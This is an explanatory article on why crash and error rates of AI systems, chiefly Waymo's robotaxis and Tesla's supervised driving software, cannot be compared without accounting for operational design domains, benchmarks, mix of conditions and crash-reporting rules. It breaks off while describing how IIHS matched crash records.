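# Comparing AI systems that operate in different deployment domains

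## What a deployment domain is and why it distorts comparisons

A deployment domain is the set of conditions in which an AI system operates, meaning the places, hours, weather and kinds of task that its maker and users give it. People usually compare AI systems by a rate, such as crashes per million miles or errors per hundred answers, and each rate is measured in a particular domain. When two systems operate in different domains, the difference between their rates reflects both how good the systems are and how hard their conditions were.

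Self-driving cars are the best-documented case. Waymo runs driverless taxis inside fixed service zones in a few American cities. Tesla sells software, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), that can drive a car "almost anywhere" while the owner watches the road. Both companies report fewer crashes than human drivers have. Waymo reports that, through June 2026, its cars had 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than average drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities. On the software's product page, Tesla claims "7x fewer major and minor collisions" than in Teslas driven without it.

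Tesla's claim of seven times fewer crashes, or about 86% fewer, does not show that its system is safer than Waymo's, even though Waymo's percentage is slightly lower. Waymo's figure covers city streets with no driver in the car, while Tesla's covers highways and streets across North America with a person ready to brake. The companies also count different kinds of crash and compare themselves with different groups of human drivers.

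### Who does the driving

The usual vocabulary for distinguishing these systems comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard known as J3016. SAE, a professional body for vehicle engineers, first issued it in January 2014. The standard defines the "dynamic driving task" as the moment-to-moment work of steering, controlling speed, watching the road and responding to what happens there, but not choosing a destination. Its six levels, from 0 to 5, describe how a person and a machine divide that task, and who provides the "fallback" when something breaks or the car reaches the limits of the conditions it can handle.

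At Level 2, the system steers and controls speed, while the driver watches the road, corrects the system's mistakes and takes over when necessary. General Motors' Super Cruise, Ford's BlueCruise and Tesla's product all work this way. These are *supervised systems*.

A Level 3 system does all the driving in certain conditions, such as a freeway traffic jam, and the person in the driver's seat may stop watching the road. That person must still take over when the system requests it. If the car reaches a crash scene it cannot get around, the system issues a request and keeps driving for at least several seconds while the person takes the wheel.

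At Level 4 the system also handles the fallback. If a component fails, a Level 4 taxi might switch on its hazard lights, pull onto the shoulder, park and summon assistance. SAE calls a system at Level 3 or above an *automated driving system* (ADS). Level 4 systems such as Waymo's, which need no supervising driver, matter most for the comparisons here. A Level 5 system would drive without human input under all conditions, but no such vehicle exists yet.

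A level records how the designers meant to divide responsibility between the driver and the system, not how well the system drives. Tesla's *Article 39*, a safety dossier that the company compiled to win approval in Europe, makes this point in the company's own defence, adding that a Level 2 system may be technically very capable. Tesla is right about the standard, and by the same reasoning "Level 4" is not proof of skill, since a shuttle that drives slowly around a campus without a driver is at Level 4. The level also applies to the feature in use rather than to the car, so one car can operate at several levels in a single trip, and an analyst has to know which miles were driven at each level.

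### The operational design domain

An automation level means little without the conditions in which it holds. The first edition of J3016 relied heavily on the term "driving mode", meaning a type of driving such as merging onto an expressway or creeping through a jam. SAE International's September 2016 revision made "operational design domain" the preferred term for many of those uses. The newer term covers limits of place, road, weather, traffic, speed and time as well as the type of driving.

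The *operational design domain* (ODD) is the set of operating conditions for which engineers designed a system or one of its features. SAE International's *J3016* (2018) illustrates the main kinds of limit with three imaginary vehicles. The first is a truck that collects parts inside a geofenced sea port and delivers them along a prescribed route to a distribution centre 30 miles away. (A geofence is a boundary on a digital map that the vehicle does not cross.) The second drives itself only on freeways with controlled access, in slow traffic, in fair weather and where the lane markings are good. The third works only on a military base, in daylight and at speeds up to 25 mph.

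Each of these limits removes something difficult. The freeway car never meets a cyclist at a junction, and the vehicle on the base never drives at night, when human crash rates are generally higher, according to Waymo. Keeping a machine out of conditions it cannot handle is sensible engineering, but it means the machine's record contains no evidence about those conditions.

In SAE's scheme, every driving automation system below Level 5 has an operational design domain (ODD), including supervised systems. Tesla's software works on any type of roadway, and its ODD can be that wide partly because a human is ready to correct the software's mistakes. An ODD is only an outer boundary. The conditions in which a system has actually driven, its *exercised domain*, are often narrower.

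Regulators have begun to require a written ODD. In June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). The draft text requires manufacturers to describe their system's geographic limits, roads, speed limits, weather, lighting and surrounding traffic, according to a summary by the law firm Sidley (*A new global milestone for autonomous vehicles*, 2026).

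### Rates, benchmarks and mix

An *event rate* is the number of events divided by the *exposure*, the amount of activity in which those events could have happened. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) counted 64 crashes of driverless Waymo cars from 2021 to 2024 that a person would typically have reported to the police (*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026). The cars drove about 50 million miles in that time, which gives roughly 1.3 crashes per million miles. Dividing by exposure matters because a growing fleet can have more crashes every year even if its driving improves.

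Whether a rate of 1.3 per million miles is good depends on the *benchmark rate*, which is the rate of a comparison group, usually human drivers. IIHS compared Waymo with people driving in the same places over the same years and found Waymo's rate 68% lower, which implies a human rate of about 4 per million miles.

Any overall rate is an average over easier and harder conditions. A *stratum* is one slice of those conditions, such as surface streets at night, and the *mix* is the share of exposure that falls in each stratum. If r₁, r₂ and so on are the rates in the strata, and w₁, w₂ and so on are the shares (which add up to 1), then the overall rate is

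R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ

The proportions of different cases in a test can change the result as much as the system's quality can. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, gives the example of an image classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. One tester measures 94% accuracy on 900 cats and 100 dogs, while another measures 86% for the same classifier on 100 cats and 900 dogs. Accuracy would be 90.7% if the test matched the ratio of cats to dogs in Germany, which is about four to three.

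Two imaginary cars drive equally well, each with 1 crash per million miles on freeways and 4 on city streets. Car A does 90% of its miles on freeways, so its overall rate is 1.3. Car B does 90% of its miles in the city, so its overall rate is 3.7, nearly three times as high. Suppose engineers then improve car B until it crashes a quarter less often than car A on both kinds of road. Its overall rate falls to about 2.8, which is still more than double car A's, so anyone comparing only the overall rates would choose the worse car.

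Real driving data differ in their mix of road types. According to Tesla, owners drove nearly 2 billion miles with its supervised software in 2025, including a little over 700 million on non-highway roads in North America. Waymo's human benchmark excludes freeways.

### Why equally good systems can have different rates

Two equally good systems can have different rates for five reasons. The most obvious is that they operate in a different mix of conditions. The rates may also count different events, use different units of exposure, reflect different human help, or differ by chance. Several of these reasons usually apply at once, and they may shift the comparison in different directions.

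Crash rates among human drivers show how much conditions matter. In the benchmarks that Waymo uses, human drivers in San Francisco have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, against 1.95 in Phoenix. Police in the two cities may record crashes differently, which would explain some of the gap. Driving skill is unlikely to explain the rest, but San Francisco's dense streets are harder to drive on. Where people can choose when to use a system, their choices also affect the conditions it operates in. Tesla acknowledges that its fleet-wide data do not control for traffic density, weather, time of day or the complexity of the situation, and that any of these could influence when owners switch the software on.

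Two organisations can also use the word "crash" for different things. IIHS estimates that around half of human drivers' crashes go unreported, including a third of those with injuries. Companies with automated cars, however, long had to report even a car that scraped its underside while turning into a parking lot. IIHS researchers reviewed 736 public-road crashes in which the automation was engaged and judged that only 22% were serious enough for an ordinary driver to have told the police. Counting all 736 would make the automated cars' crash rate look more than four times as high as counting only the serious ones. Tesla also had to find comparable crashes when it estimated an American average for major collisions. It used a federal sample of crashes after which at least one passenger vehicle needed towing, because those came closest to the events its own cars record.

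Exposure units cause less obvious errors. A car that averages 15 mph in town and a car that averages 60 mph on the freeway may both crash once per million miles, yet the second crashes four times as often per hour of driving. Even when every rate is measured in miles, the miles must cover the same vehicles as the crashes. In an example from Waymo, two people each drive 100 miles and then collide with each other, which makes one crash in 200 miles, or 0.5 per 100 miles. A robotaxi then drives 100 miles and collides with a car from outside its fleet, which makes one crash in 100 fleet miles, or 1 per 100 miles. The robotaxi appears twice as dangerous, although every driver had one crash in 100 miles, because the first calculation includes both cars' miles and the second leaves out the other car's. Counting crashed vehicles instead of crashes removes the discrepancy. The American rate for 2022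 is 1.9 crashes per million miles, but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. For some systems, no rate can be calculated from public data. Of the companies in the IIHS study, only Waymo published its driverless mileage.

Human help matters most when one of the systems is supervised. If a Tesla drifts towards a parked truck and the owner grabs the wheel in time, the collision statistics don't include the event. The low collision rate is therefore the result of the driver and the software together, and Tesla more or less concedes this when it lists the driver's ability to take over among the causes of its results. The software alone would not necessarily do worse by some fixed amount. IIHS points out that supervising is monotonous, that attention fades and that many drivers trust the technology too much, so the human may be adding some risk while removing much more. For Waymo, IIHS avoided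 this problem by excluding the 25 of 89 police-reportable crashes that happened under supervision.

Chance can also distort comparisons, because crashes are rare and a small fleet can have a good or bad year by luck. The same IIHS study put Waymo's crash rate 76% below the human rate in Phoenix and 4% above it in Austin, where service had barely begun and the sample was small. The Austin figure is very weak evidence that the cars drove worse there. Waymo illustrates the general problem with a school exam that 30% of a district's pupils fail. If 10 pupils in a class of 20 fail, the class has a far higher failure rate than the district, but the difference could still be due to luck by the usual statistical test. Adding more pupils to the district's total would hardly help, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the small size of the class.

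### Domains outside driving

The same arithmetic applies to AI systems that don't drive. If a chatbot declines some questions, its domain is the questions it accepts, and its error rate covers only those. Suppose one model answers 60 questions out of 100 and gets 3 wrong, an error rate of 5%, while another answers all 100 and gets 12 wrong. The second may have made the same 3 mistakes on the 60 questions they both answered and the other 9 on questions the first never attempted. An agent that does only one kind of task, such as processing refunds, is like the truck on its prescribed route. Its completion rate may be excellent, while a general-purpose agent may have a lower rate because it also attempts work the refund agent cannot do. Developers set these limits through training, instructions and product design, much as Waymo sets its service area, but they seldom publish anything as explicit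 as an ODD, and users often discover the limits only when a request falls outside them.

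## Choosing the question and describing each domain

Anyone comparing two AI systems has to decide what the comparison is for before collecting any rates. A passenger wants to know how risky tonight's ride is. A delivery company choosing which driving software to license wants to know how two products would perform on its own routes. A city government wants fewer people hurt on its roads, whoever is driving. Each needs a different calculation, and these calculations can rank the same two systems differently.

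### Three questions about the same two systems

The passenger is asking about *current risk*, the crash rate where the system runs now. For system A this is the overall rate defined earlier, with Σ standing for a sum over all the strata s:

R(A) = Σ wₛ(A) × rₛ(A)

Each system keeps its own mix here. A robotaxi that avoids fast roads rightly gets credit for this, because its passengers avoid them too. An insurer pricing next year's cover for the same fleet in the same city can also use R without adjusting for difficulty.

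The delivery company is asking about *like-for-like risk*. It gives both systems one common mix, mₛ, and keeps each system's own rates within the strata:

L(A) = Σ mₛ × rₛ(A) and L(B) = Σ mₛ × rₛ(B)

In the earlier example, the improved car B has a higher current risk than car A, but its like-for-like risk is a quarter lower whatever the mix. In real cases, the result usually depends on the mix. If A does better on freeways and B does better in town, the car with the lower like-for-like risk depends on mₛ, and the company should use the mix of its own routes. It also needs a rate for every stratum in that mix. If a tenth of its deliveries happen in snow and A has never driven in snow, the company cannot calculate L(A).

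The city is asking about *total harm*. A restricted system leaves some trips to somebody else, and crashes on those trips hurt people too. Let c be the system's coverage, here the share of all the miles people want to travel that it accepts, and let h be the crash rate of whoever drives the rest. Then

T(A) = c × R(A) + (1 − c) × h

### Counting the trips that a system refuses

Suppose system A accepts 40% of a city's trips and has 1 crash per million miles on them, while human drivers do the other 60% with 4 crashes per million miles. System B accepts every trip and has 2.5 crashes per million miles. The totals are

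T(A) = 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 4 = 2.8

T(B) = 1 × 2.5 = 2.5

A is much safer per mile driven, but the city has fewer crashes with B (250 per 100 million miles of travel) than with A (280). A could match B's total by accepting half of all trips at its present crash rate. If the extra trips were harder and raised A's rate to 1.5 crashes per million miles, it would have to accept 60%.

This calculation assumes that all trips are equally long, so 40% of trips is 40% of miles. If the refused trips are twice as long as the accepted ones, A covers only a quarter of the miles and its total rises to 3.25. The calculation also assumes that humans crash as often on the refused trips as they do in general. A cautious system probably refuses the harder trips, where people crash more too. With a human rate of 6 on those trips, A's total would be 4.0. With a human rate of 3, it would be 2.2, and A would beat B.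 The two systems tie at a human rate of 3.5, so the city's decision depends on the human crash rate on the refused trips, which is in neither company's safety record.

The example does not show which system has the lower like-for-like risk, because B's 2.5 is an average over all trips. B might have 1 crash per million miles on the trips that A accepts and 3.5 on the others. The two systems would then drive equally well, and A's lower rate would come only from declining the trips on which B has most of its crashes. If B instead has 2.5 crashes per million miles on every kind of trip, the city should use both systems. Sending A on the 40% it accepts and B on the rest would lower the overall rate to 1.9.

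### Credit for avoiding hard conditions

People disagree about whether a company deserves credit for keeping its cars out of difficult conditions, and snow is the clearest case. Waymo's *Statement and Map of Operational Design Domain* (2026), filed with California's regulators, rules out driverless operation when snow or ice has widely accumulated on the road. Waymo has since opened driverless rides in Denver. According to The Next Web's *Waymo opens driverless rides in Denver, San Diego and Tampa*, Denver averages about 56 inches of snow a year, compared with under five in Nashville, previously the coldest city with a Waymo service. The company did not say whether its cars would drive in snow there.

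Defenders of restricting a system's operating conditions regard it as ordinary safety engineering. An airline can cancel flights in an ice storm without implying that its pilots are bad, and nobody would want it to fly just to make its statistics comparable. European law likewise treats the weather that an automated driving system can handle as part of its approved design domain, and requires the car to bring itself to safety when it reaches the limit.

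Critics reply that a fleet-wide crash rate encourages people to assume the cars can also handle snow. Gizmodo contrasted Waymo's "winter-free zones" with Tesla's owners, who have served as a "litmus test" for automated driving in bad weather. Waymo's own figures partly support the criticism. Its *Creating an All Weather Driver* (2025) reported tens of thousands of miles in snowy conditions, equivalent to less than 0.1% of the more than 100 million fully autonomous miles the company had driven by then.

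A system may also be available in a wide range of conditions without having been shown to work in all of them. Gizmodo also noted that Tesla owners on Reddit had warned one another not to rely on the software in snow. In its owner's manual, under *Full Self-Driving (Supervised) Limitations*, Tesla warns that rain, snow, fog and direct sun can significantly degrade performance. Being allowed to turn a system on in a blizzard is weak evidence that it can drive in one, particularly if most owners take over.

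Much of the dispute disappears once the question is specified. For current risk, restriction deserves full credit because the passengers are safer. For like-for-like risk, it deserves neither credit nor a penalty, because neither Waymo's low crash rate elsewhere nor its absence from icy roads shows whether its cars can handle ice. For total harm, the credit depends on what the refused passengers do. A refusal on a snowy evening prevents harm if the passenger takes a train or stays at home, although missing a trip is also a drawback. If the passenger drives an old car on worn tyres instead, the refusal has moved the risk to someone else and may have increased it.

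### Which human drivers to compare with

Most published claims compare a system with people, and estimating total harm also requires a human rate, so the analyst has to choose which people to use. In *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues distinguish questions about the "status quo", meaning the drivers now on the road, from questions about "expectations", meaning how well a machine ought to drive. They all work for Waymo, and they treat the status quo, which is usually easier to beat, as the main benchmark and the alternatives as secondary.

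A benchmark of "all current drivers" needs a date and a place, because crash rates vary with both. Scanlon and colleagues put American road deaths at 3.35 per 100 million miles in 1976 and 1.20 in 2024. Differences between places can be even larger. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Gets Scientific* (2026) reproduces Waymo's finding that, on surface streets, drivers in Memphis have fatal crashes at 8.4 times the rate of drivers in Boston. A robotaxi as safe as the average driver in the two cities combined could be much safer than Memphis drivers but much more dangerous than Boston drivers. Scanlon and colleagues found that many researchers still compare local fleets with national averages, probably because government agencies publish those figures ready-made. The right local benchmark can also change as a fleet expands into busier districts.

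Tesla uses an American average partly because, as it points out, its cars share the road with every other make. That is a good reason if the question concerns the public as a whole, but for the owner of a new Tesla deciding whether to switch the software on, the alternative is to drive the same car by hand. Tesla's European dossier shows how much the choice of comparison matters. It reports 40–69% fewer major collisions per mile with the software on, depending on the type of road, than in manually driven Teslas with active safety features, and 71–90% fewer than in Teslas without those features. The two results differ only because of the human drivers and their cars, since the software's own record is the same in both comparisons.

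A stricter benchmark leaves out bad human driving. Goodall (2021), in *Potential Crash Rate Benchmarks for Automated Vehicles*, objects that a machine with an average crash rate is "somewhere between drunk and sober". He estimates the crash rate of a "model driver", someone who is sober, rested, attentive and cautious. His data come from a study that recorded more than 3,500 American drivers over 30 million miles, so that researchers could see how people behaved both when they crashed and when they didn't.

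Only 12.3% of the crashes happened during model driving. Goodall infers, from published figures on distraction, that model driving made up about 18.7% of all driving. The crash rate for driving in general is therefore about 0.187 ÷ 0.123, or 1.5, times the model driver's. The general rate was 20.2 crashes per million miles, so the model driver's rate was about 13.5, a third lower. A machine with 15 crashes per million miles, by the same definition, would crash 26% less often than the average driver but 11% more often than the model driver.

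Nearly all of that improvement comes from paying attention. Removing drunk driving alone lowers the rate only from 20.2 to 20.1, whereas removing inattention lowers it to 13.5. These figures include low-speed bumps that cause no damage. Alcohol plays a larger part in deadly crashes, so Goodall's estimate for deaths, which applies the same one-third reduction, is a rough guide at best. The public may also want automated cars to be safer than a model human driver. From a survey of 499 Tianjin residents, which Goodall reviews, researchers concluded that people would tolerate automated cars that were 75–80% safer than human drivers and broadly accept them at 99% safer.

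For total harm, h should be the rate of the people who would otherwise drive. If a robotaxi's late-night passengers would otherwise have driven home from bars, that rate may be well above the local average. The model driver is the wrong choice for total harm, because refusing a robotaxi does not put a model driver on the road instead. It makes more sense as a licensing standard, for a regulator who sees no reason to approve a machine that only matches a population including drunk and distracted drivers.

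### Listing the conditions

The next step is to describe each domain precisely enough that two analysts would put the same mile in the same stratum. Engineers have drawn up long checklists for this. In Britain, Khastgir (2020), in *Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)*, a specification known as PAS 1883, divided conditions into three groups:

- Scenery covers everything that doesn't move, including road types, lane widths, junctions, tunnels, roadworks and the road surface.
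- Environmental conditions cover wind, rain, snow, fog, dust, light and the vehicle's radio and satellite connections.
- Dynamic elements cover traffic, pedestrians, animals and emergency vehicles, along with the speed of the automated vehicle itself.

ISO kept the same three groups in its international standard, ISO 34503 (2023), which it wrote mainly for systems at Levels 3 and 4. The British Standards Institution then turned its own document into a guide to applying the international standard (*Operational design domain implementation of BS ISO 34503:2023 guide*, 2025).

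The checklists are most useful where they replace words with measurements. Two manufacturers can both say that their cars drive in rain but mean very different amounts of it. Khastgir's suggested scale runs from light rain, below 2.5 mm an hour, to cloudbursts, above 100 mm an hour. He grades snow by visibility, which is less than half a kilometre in heavy snow. Daytime means more than 2,000 lux and night less than 1 lux, with dusk and well-lit streets in between. In one of his worked examples, a trial in London's Queen Elizabeth Olympic Park, the vehicle could use paths shared with pedestrians, in winds up to 15 metres per second and rain up to 10 mm an hour, but not public roads or icy surfaces.

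A checklist with one line per attribute can still mislead, because conditions interact. Khastgir gives the example of a car that may use motorways only when it isn't raining. The checklist would have a "yes" for motorways and a "yes" for rain, and a reader would wrongly conclude that the car drives on motorways in the rain. Separate mileage figures have the same weakness. If a fleet drives 20% of its miles in rain and 50% on freeways, anywhere from 0% to 20% of its miles could be on rainy freeways. An analyst who needs a crash rate for rainy freeways has to ask for the number of miles driven on freeways in the rain.

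### Permitted and exercised conditions

A completed checklist describes what a system may do. Waymo's California statement covers freeways, city streets, rural roads, parking lots and driveways within a mapped area, at every speed limit and at all hours. In the same document, Waymo reserves the right to restrict some or all of the cars at particular times of day, around certain road features or in certain weather. It can change these restrictions without changing the published domain, so an outsider cannot tell from the statement where the cars drove in a given month.

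When Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in Phoenix, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area, it was still planning them for Austin and Atlanta, according to Electrek. Riders in different cities were therefore using the same technology in different exercised domains. Scanlon and colleagues note that Waymo publishes its mileage by small map cell, which lets researchers reconstruct where the cars drove. Researchers would need other data to determine the weather the cars drove in.

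Owners of a supervised driving system mostly decide when and where to use it. Shaikh (2026), in *Tesla Reveals Supervised FSD Has Driven Over 8.2 Billion Miles*, reports that more than 3 billion of those miles were in cities. EVWire (2026) reports that owners in five European countries drove 41.9 million kilometres on highways with the software between April and July 2026. Neither figure shows how often owners switched the software off because the next stretch looked difficult. The safety engineer Koopman, in *New Tesla FSD safety data*, divided an earlier total of 6.4 billion miles by the roughly 2.9 million equipped cars in the United States and got about 2,200 miles per car, less than many people drive in three months. Some owners may use the software constantly and others never. Either way, a large part of these cars' driving happens without it, and nobody outside Tesla can tell whether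 that part is harder.

ISO 34503 has a separate term, *target operational domain*, for the real conditions where someone intends to deploy a system. These can include conditions outside the design domain, such as a freak hailstorm. ISO warns that no written domain will cover everything a vehicle meets in practice, so the vehicle's behaviour at the boundary belongs in the description too.

### What happens at the boundary

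Khastgir describes several responses to worsening conditions. A car might be allowed to drive at 70 mph in the dry but only 40 mph in rain, so it slows down and keeps going. A Level 3 system can ask the person in the driver's seat to take over. A system can also perform a *minimal risk manoeuvre*, which brings the car to a stable stop, called a minimal risk condition. Waymo designed its driverless cars to reach that condition by themselves. When a trained driver is on board, the car also alerts the driver, who may continue the trip manually.

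How a car responds to heavy rain affects the data. A car that slows down adds miles in heavy rain to its own record, while a car that hands control to a human adds them to the human's record. A car that stops adds no miles, although a stationary car on a wet road can be a hazard. A good description therefore includes each response and how often it happens.

For Level 2 systems, Khastgir recommends preventing drivers from switching the feature on outside its domain. Tesla's manual mostly relies on warnings. It lists situations that may need intervention, including construction zones, unprotected turns across fast traffic and debris in the road, and adds that the car can suddenly swerve even when conditions appear normal. The list helps drivers see where to be careful, but it doesn't give analysts a definite boundary for the domain.

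| | Waymo's robotaxi in California | Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) |
|---|---|---|
| Place | A mapped service area | Almost anywhere in the countries where Tesla offers it |
| Roads | All types, at all speed limits | All types, with warnings about narrow roads, sharp curves and construction zones |
| Weather | Rain and fog, but no driverless trips on widespread snow or ice | Warnings about rain, snow, fog and direct sun |
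| Light | All hours | Warning about low light |
| Who narrows the domain day to day | The company | The owner |
| Exercised so far | About 270 million autonomous miles across all cities, according to Waymo (2026) | More than 8.2 billion supervised miles by February 2026, according to Shaikh |
| At the boundary | The car brings itself to a minimal risk condition | The driver takes over |

The two systems are permitted on similar roads and at similar hours. They differ more in geography, in who decides when to use the system, and in who drives when conditions become too hard for it.

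### Deriving a domain from data

Experts usually write a design domain before a system exists. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, work in the opposite direction and derive it from records of operation. They treat each recorded state as a point in a space with one dimension per condition, such as speed or altitude. Around each point i they place a bell-shaped function, αᵢ, which equals 1 at the point itself and falls towards 0 with distance. They then combine the functions:

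α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) × (1 − α₂(x)) × … × (1 − αₙ(x))

If a new state lies near two recorded points that each give it a score of 0.6, its combined score is 1 − 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.84. States that score above a threshold count as inside the domain. The researchers set the threshold using records they had kept back, so that it excludes no more than an agreed share of genuine states. If they know that certain states belong outside the domain, they shrink the nearby functions until those states score below the threshold. The score declines gradually, so a monitor could also warn an operator before a vehicle reaches the edge of the domain.

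The method handles combinations that a simpler outline misses. In a test on data from an aircraft collision-avoidance system, the researchers excluded one region and checked whether each method would wrongly include it. The tightest convex shape around the data, roughly what a rubber sheet stretched around it would enclose, included 55% of the test points in that region. The new method included 4%, and 0.6% after the researchers marked the region as off limits.

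Christensen and colleagues also compared the derived domain with one already known from the aircraft system's specification. More than 99% of the states that the method accepted belonged to the known domain. But with the threshold set to exclude about a tenth of genuine recorded states, it accepted only 59% of the test points inside the known domain for vertical manoeuvres and 46% for horizontal ones, because the recorded flights had never visited large parts of that domain. The method is therefore better suited to mapping where a system has operated than where it is permitted to operate. Christensen and colleagues say that it shows where data are dense, not where operation is safe. For example, the derived domain of a fleet that often drove dangerously in fog would include fog.

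The derived map also doesn't show the mix, meaning the proportion of each kind of situation. The researchers merge near-identical records before drawing the map, so a state that a vehicle entered a thousand times shapes the domain no more than one it entered once. Wiesbrock adds these proportions by assigning a probability to each class of situation. He calls the result a *probabilistically extended ontology*, where an ontology is a structured list of the things in a domain and their properties. If 3/7 of the animals in a set of photographs are dogs and a third of the dogs are black, the class "black dog" has a probability of 1/7. In the notation used here, each class is a stratum and its probability is wₛ or mₛ.

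A real road or railway has too many combinations for anyone to assign each a probability by hand. Wiesbrock has the modeller enter the share of each attribute, such as the proportion of rainy days, and describe how the attributes depend on one another, for instance that it is warmer in summer. An algorithm then calculates the probability of each combination. He also proposes splitting each class until the system is about equally likely to fail anywhere inside it. By that rule, an analyst should separate wet freeways from dry ones if their crash rates differ, and can ignore the colour of the road signs if it doesn't affect them. Wiesbrock concedes that hardly anyone could do this completely, but argues that even a rough model of the proportions gives better test results than none.

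Analysts could build one such model from a city's traffic and weather statistics to get mₛ, then compare it with wₛ from a fleet's mileage records. If a stratum has a large mₛ but a wₛ close to zero, the fleet has almost no record of that part of the city's driving.

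## Counting the same events over the same exposure

After describing two domains, an analyst needs to check that both records define a crash the same way and that both crash rates use the same kind of exposure. Crashes are recorded under different rules for automated cars and human drivers, and correcting for this can change a result by more than the difference in safety the analyst set out to measure.

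### What the federal order collects

In the United States, crash reports for automated cars come mainly from the Standing General Order, which the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) first issued in 2021. The order applies to about a hundred named companies and covers both automated driving systems and Level 2 systems, which a driver must supervise. A crash can count if the system was running at any time in the 30 seconds before impact, so it can still count if the driver switches the system off at the last moment.

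Until June 2025, companies with automated driving systems had to report contact that caused any property damage, however slight. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) narrowed this requirement. Companies must now report a crash within five days if it kills someone, sends anyone to hospital or sets off an airbag, or if a pedestrian, cyclist, motorcyclist or other "vulnerable road user" is struck. For automated driving systems, but not for Level 2 systems, companies must also report within five days if a vehicle is towed. Companies with automated driving systems must report lesser crashes monthly if the damage probably exceeds $1,000. Below that amount, they report only if their car hit something or was the only vehicle involved.

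If another car bumps a driverless taxi at a red light and does $600 of damage, the taxi's operator no longer has to report the crash, though it did in 2024. If the taxi bumps the car in front and does the same damage, the operator still has to report it. If a car with a Level 2 system hits a wall with the system on and needs $8,000 of repairs and a tow truck, the manufacturer doesn't have to report it, provided no airbag went off and nobody went to hospital.

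A fleet's reported crashes could therefore have fallen after June 2025 even if its driving did not change. For the same reason, the share of reports in which the automated car hit something, rather than being hit, would tend to rise.

Automated driving systems and Level 2 systems are also hard to compare with each other. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026) estimates that companies will report about 5,425 crashes a year for automated driving systems and 3,704 for Level 2 systems. Millions of cars have Level 2 systems and far fewer have automated driving systems, but companies have to report a much larger share of the minor crashes involving automated driving systems.

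Manufacturers also don't hear about every crash. A robotaxi operator owns its cars and equips them with many sensors, whereas most Level 2 cars belong to private owners, and some send little or no crash data to the manufacturer. A company must report a crash only once it has received "notice" of it from any source. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* describes two fatal crashes involving Ford's BlueCruise. Ford learned of one from a social media post two weeks later, and of the other when federal investigators called a month later. A manufacturer with better data links may report more crashes simply because it knows about more of them, according to NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*.

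Comparing domains is also harder because companies may ask NHTSA to keep parts of the crash reporting form confidential, including whether the car was within its operational design domain (ODD), the software version, and the written account of the crash.

### What police records leave out

Records of human drivers' crashes usually come from the police, and reporting rules vary by state. A crash is reportable in Arizona at $300 of damage and in California at $1,000, while Pennsylvania requires that a vehicle needed towing. California's state database is also incomplete because local police must send in injury crashes but not crashes that only damaged property. Some police forces send part of their property-damage crashes, and others send none.

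Drivers also fail to report many crashes that meet the threshold. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2023) compare two estimates of this underreporting in *Benchmarks for Retrospective Automated Driving System Crash Rate Analysis*. NHTSA used a telephone survey and insurance records to estimate that 60% of damage-only crashes and 32% of crashes with non-fatal injuries are not reported to the police. Researchers at Virginia Tech used cars fitted with cameras and sensors, and estimated that 84% of damage-only crashes go unreported. Each reported damage-only crash therefore represents 2.5 actual crashes under the first estimate and 6.25 under the second.

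The choice between these estimates can reverse a conclusion. For passenger vehicles on American surface streets in 2022, the police-reported rate was 4.10 crashed vehicles per million miles. The first correction raises it to 8.94 and the second to 19.8. A robotaxi fleet that reported every scrape and had 10 crashes per million miles would have a rate more than double the uncorrected human rate, 12% above the first corrected rate and 49% below the second.

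One way to avoid this uncertainty is to compare only severe crashes, because people seldom conceal them and both sets of records define them similarly. Scanlon and colleagues recommend using crashes that set off an airbag, cause a suspected serious injury or kill someone. They advise against using all crashes in which a vehicle was towed, because an automated car may need towing after a minor knock to a sensor, when a person would have driven home. Severe crashes are rarer, so a fleet must drive many more miles before its crash rate is reliable. Police records are also incomplete for severe crashes. When public health researchers in San Francisco checked hospital records, they found no police report for 39% of severely injured vehicle occupants.

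### Crashes and crashed vehicles

As Waymo's example of the colliding drivers showed, a crash between two cars counts once in a crash rate but twice in a rate of crashed vehicles. Mixing the two units can reverse a comparison. Suppose the human drivers in a town cover 10 million miles in a year and have 20 crashes, each between two cars. Their rate is 2 crashes, or 4 crashed cars, per million miles. A robotaxi fleet with 3 crashes in 1 million miles should be compared with the 4 crashed cars, which makes its rate 25% lower than the human drivers' rate. Comparing it with the 2 crashes would make its rate look 50% higher.

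The crashes that American police recorded in 2022 involved 1.78 vehicles on average. A self-driving fleet's crash rate counts each of its vehicles that crashes, so the comparable human rate is crashed vehicles per mile. If an analyst used human crashes per mile instead, a fleet exactly as safe as the average driver would appear 78% more dangerous. Scanlon and colleagues found this error in five earlier studies.

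Death rates cause a similar problem, but the error can be in either direction. If a car carrying four people hits a tree and all of them die, the record contains four deaths, one fatal crash and one vehicle in a fatal crash. If two cars collide and one person dies, it contains one death, one fatal crash and two vehicles. The commonly cited American figure of 1.20 deaths per 100 million miles counts people, so an analyst cannot compare it directly with the number of fatal crashes involving a fleet's cars. The analyst should instead count vehicles in fatal crashes from the raw records.

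### How IIHS matched the records

Kusano, Scanlon and other Waymo researchers have dealt with unreported crashes by raising the human crash figures. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), the full version of the IIHS study, instead left out the automated cars' crashes that people would not have reported.

The researchers began with 1,692 records that companies filed under the Standing General Order between July 2021 and December 2024. Many were duplicates, either because a company had filed updates on the same crash or because two firms had reported it separately, as General Motors and its robotaxi subsidiary Cruise routinely did. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents. The researchers then removed 239 that happened off public roads, were not really crashes (a parking gate coming down on a car, for example) or happened under manual driving. They also removed two that had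 no usable description, which left 736.

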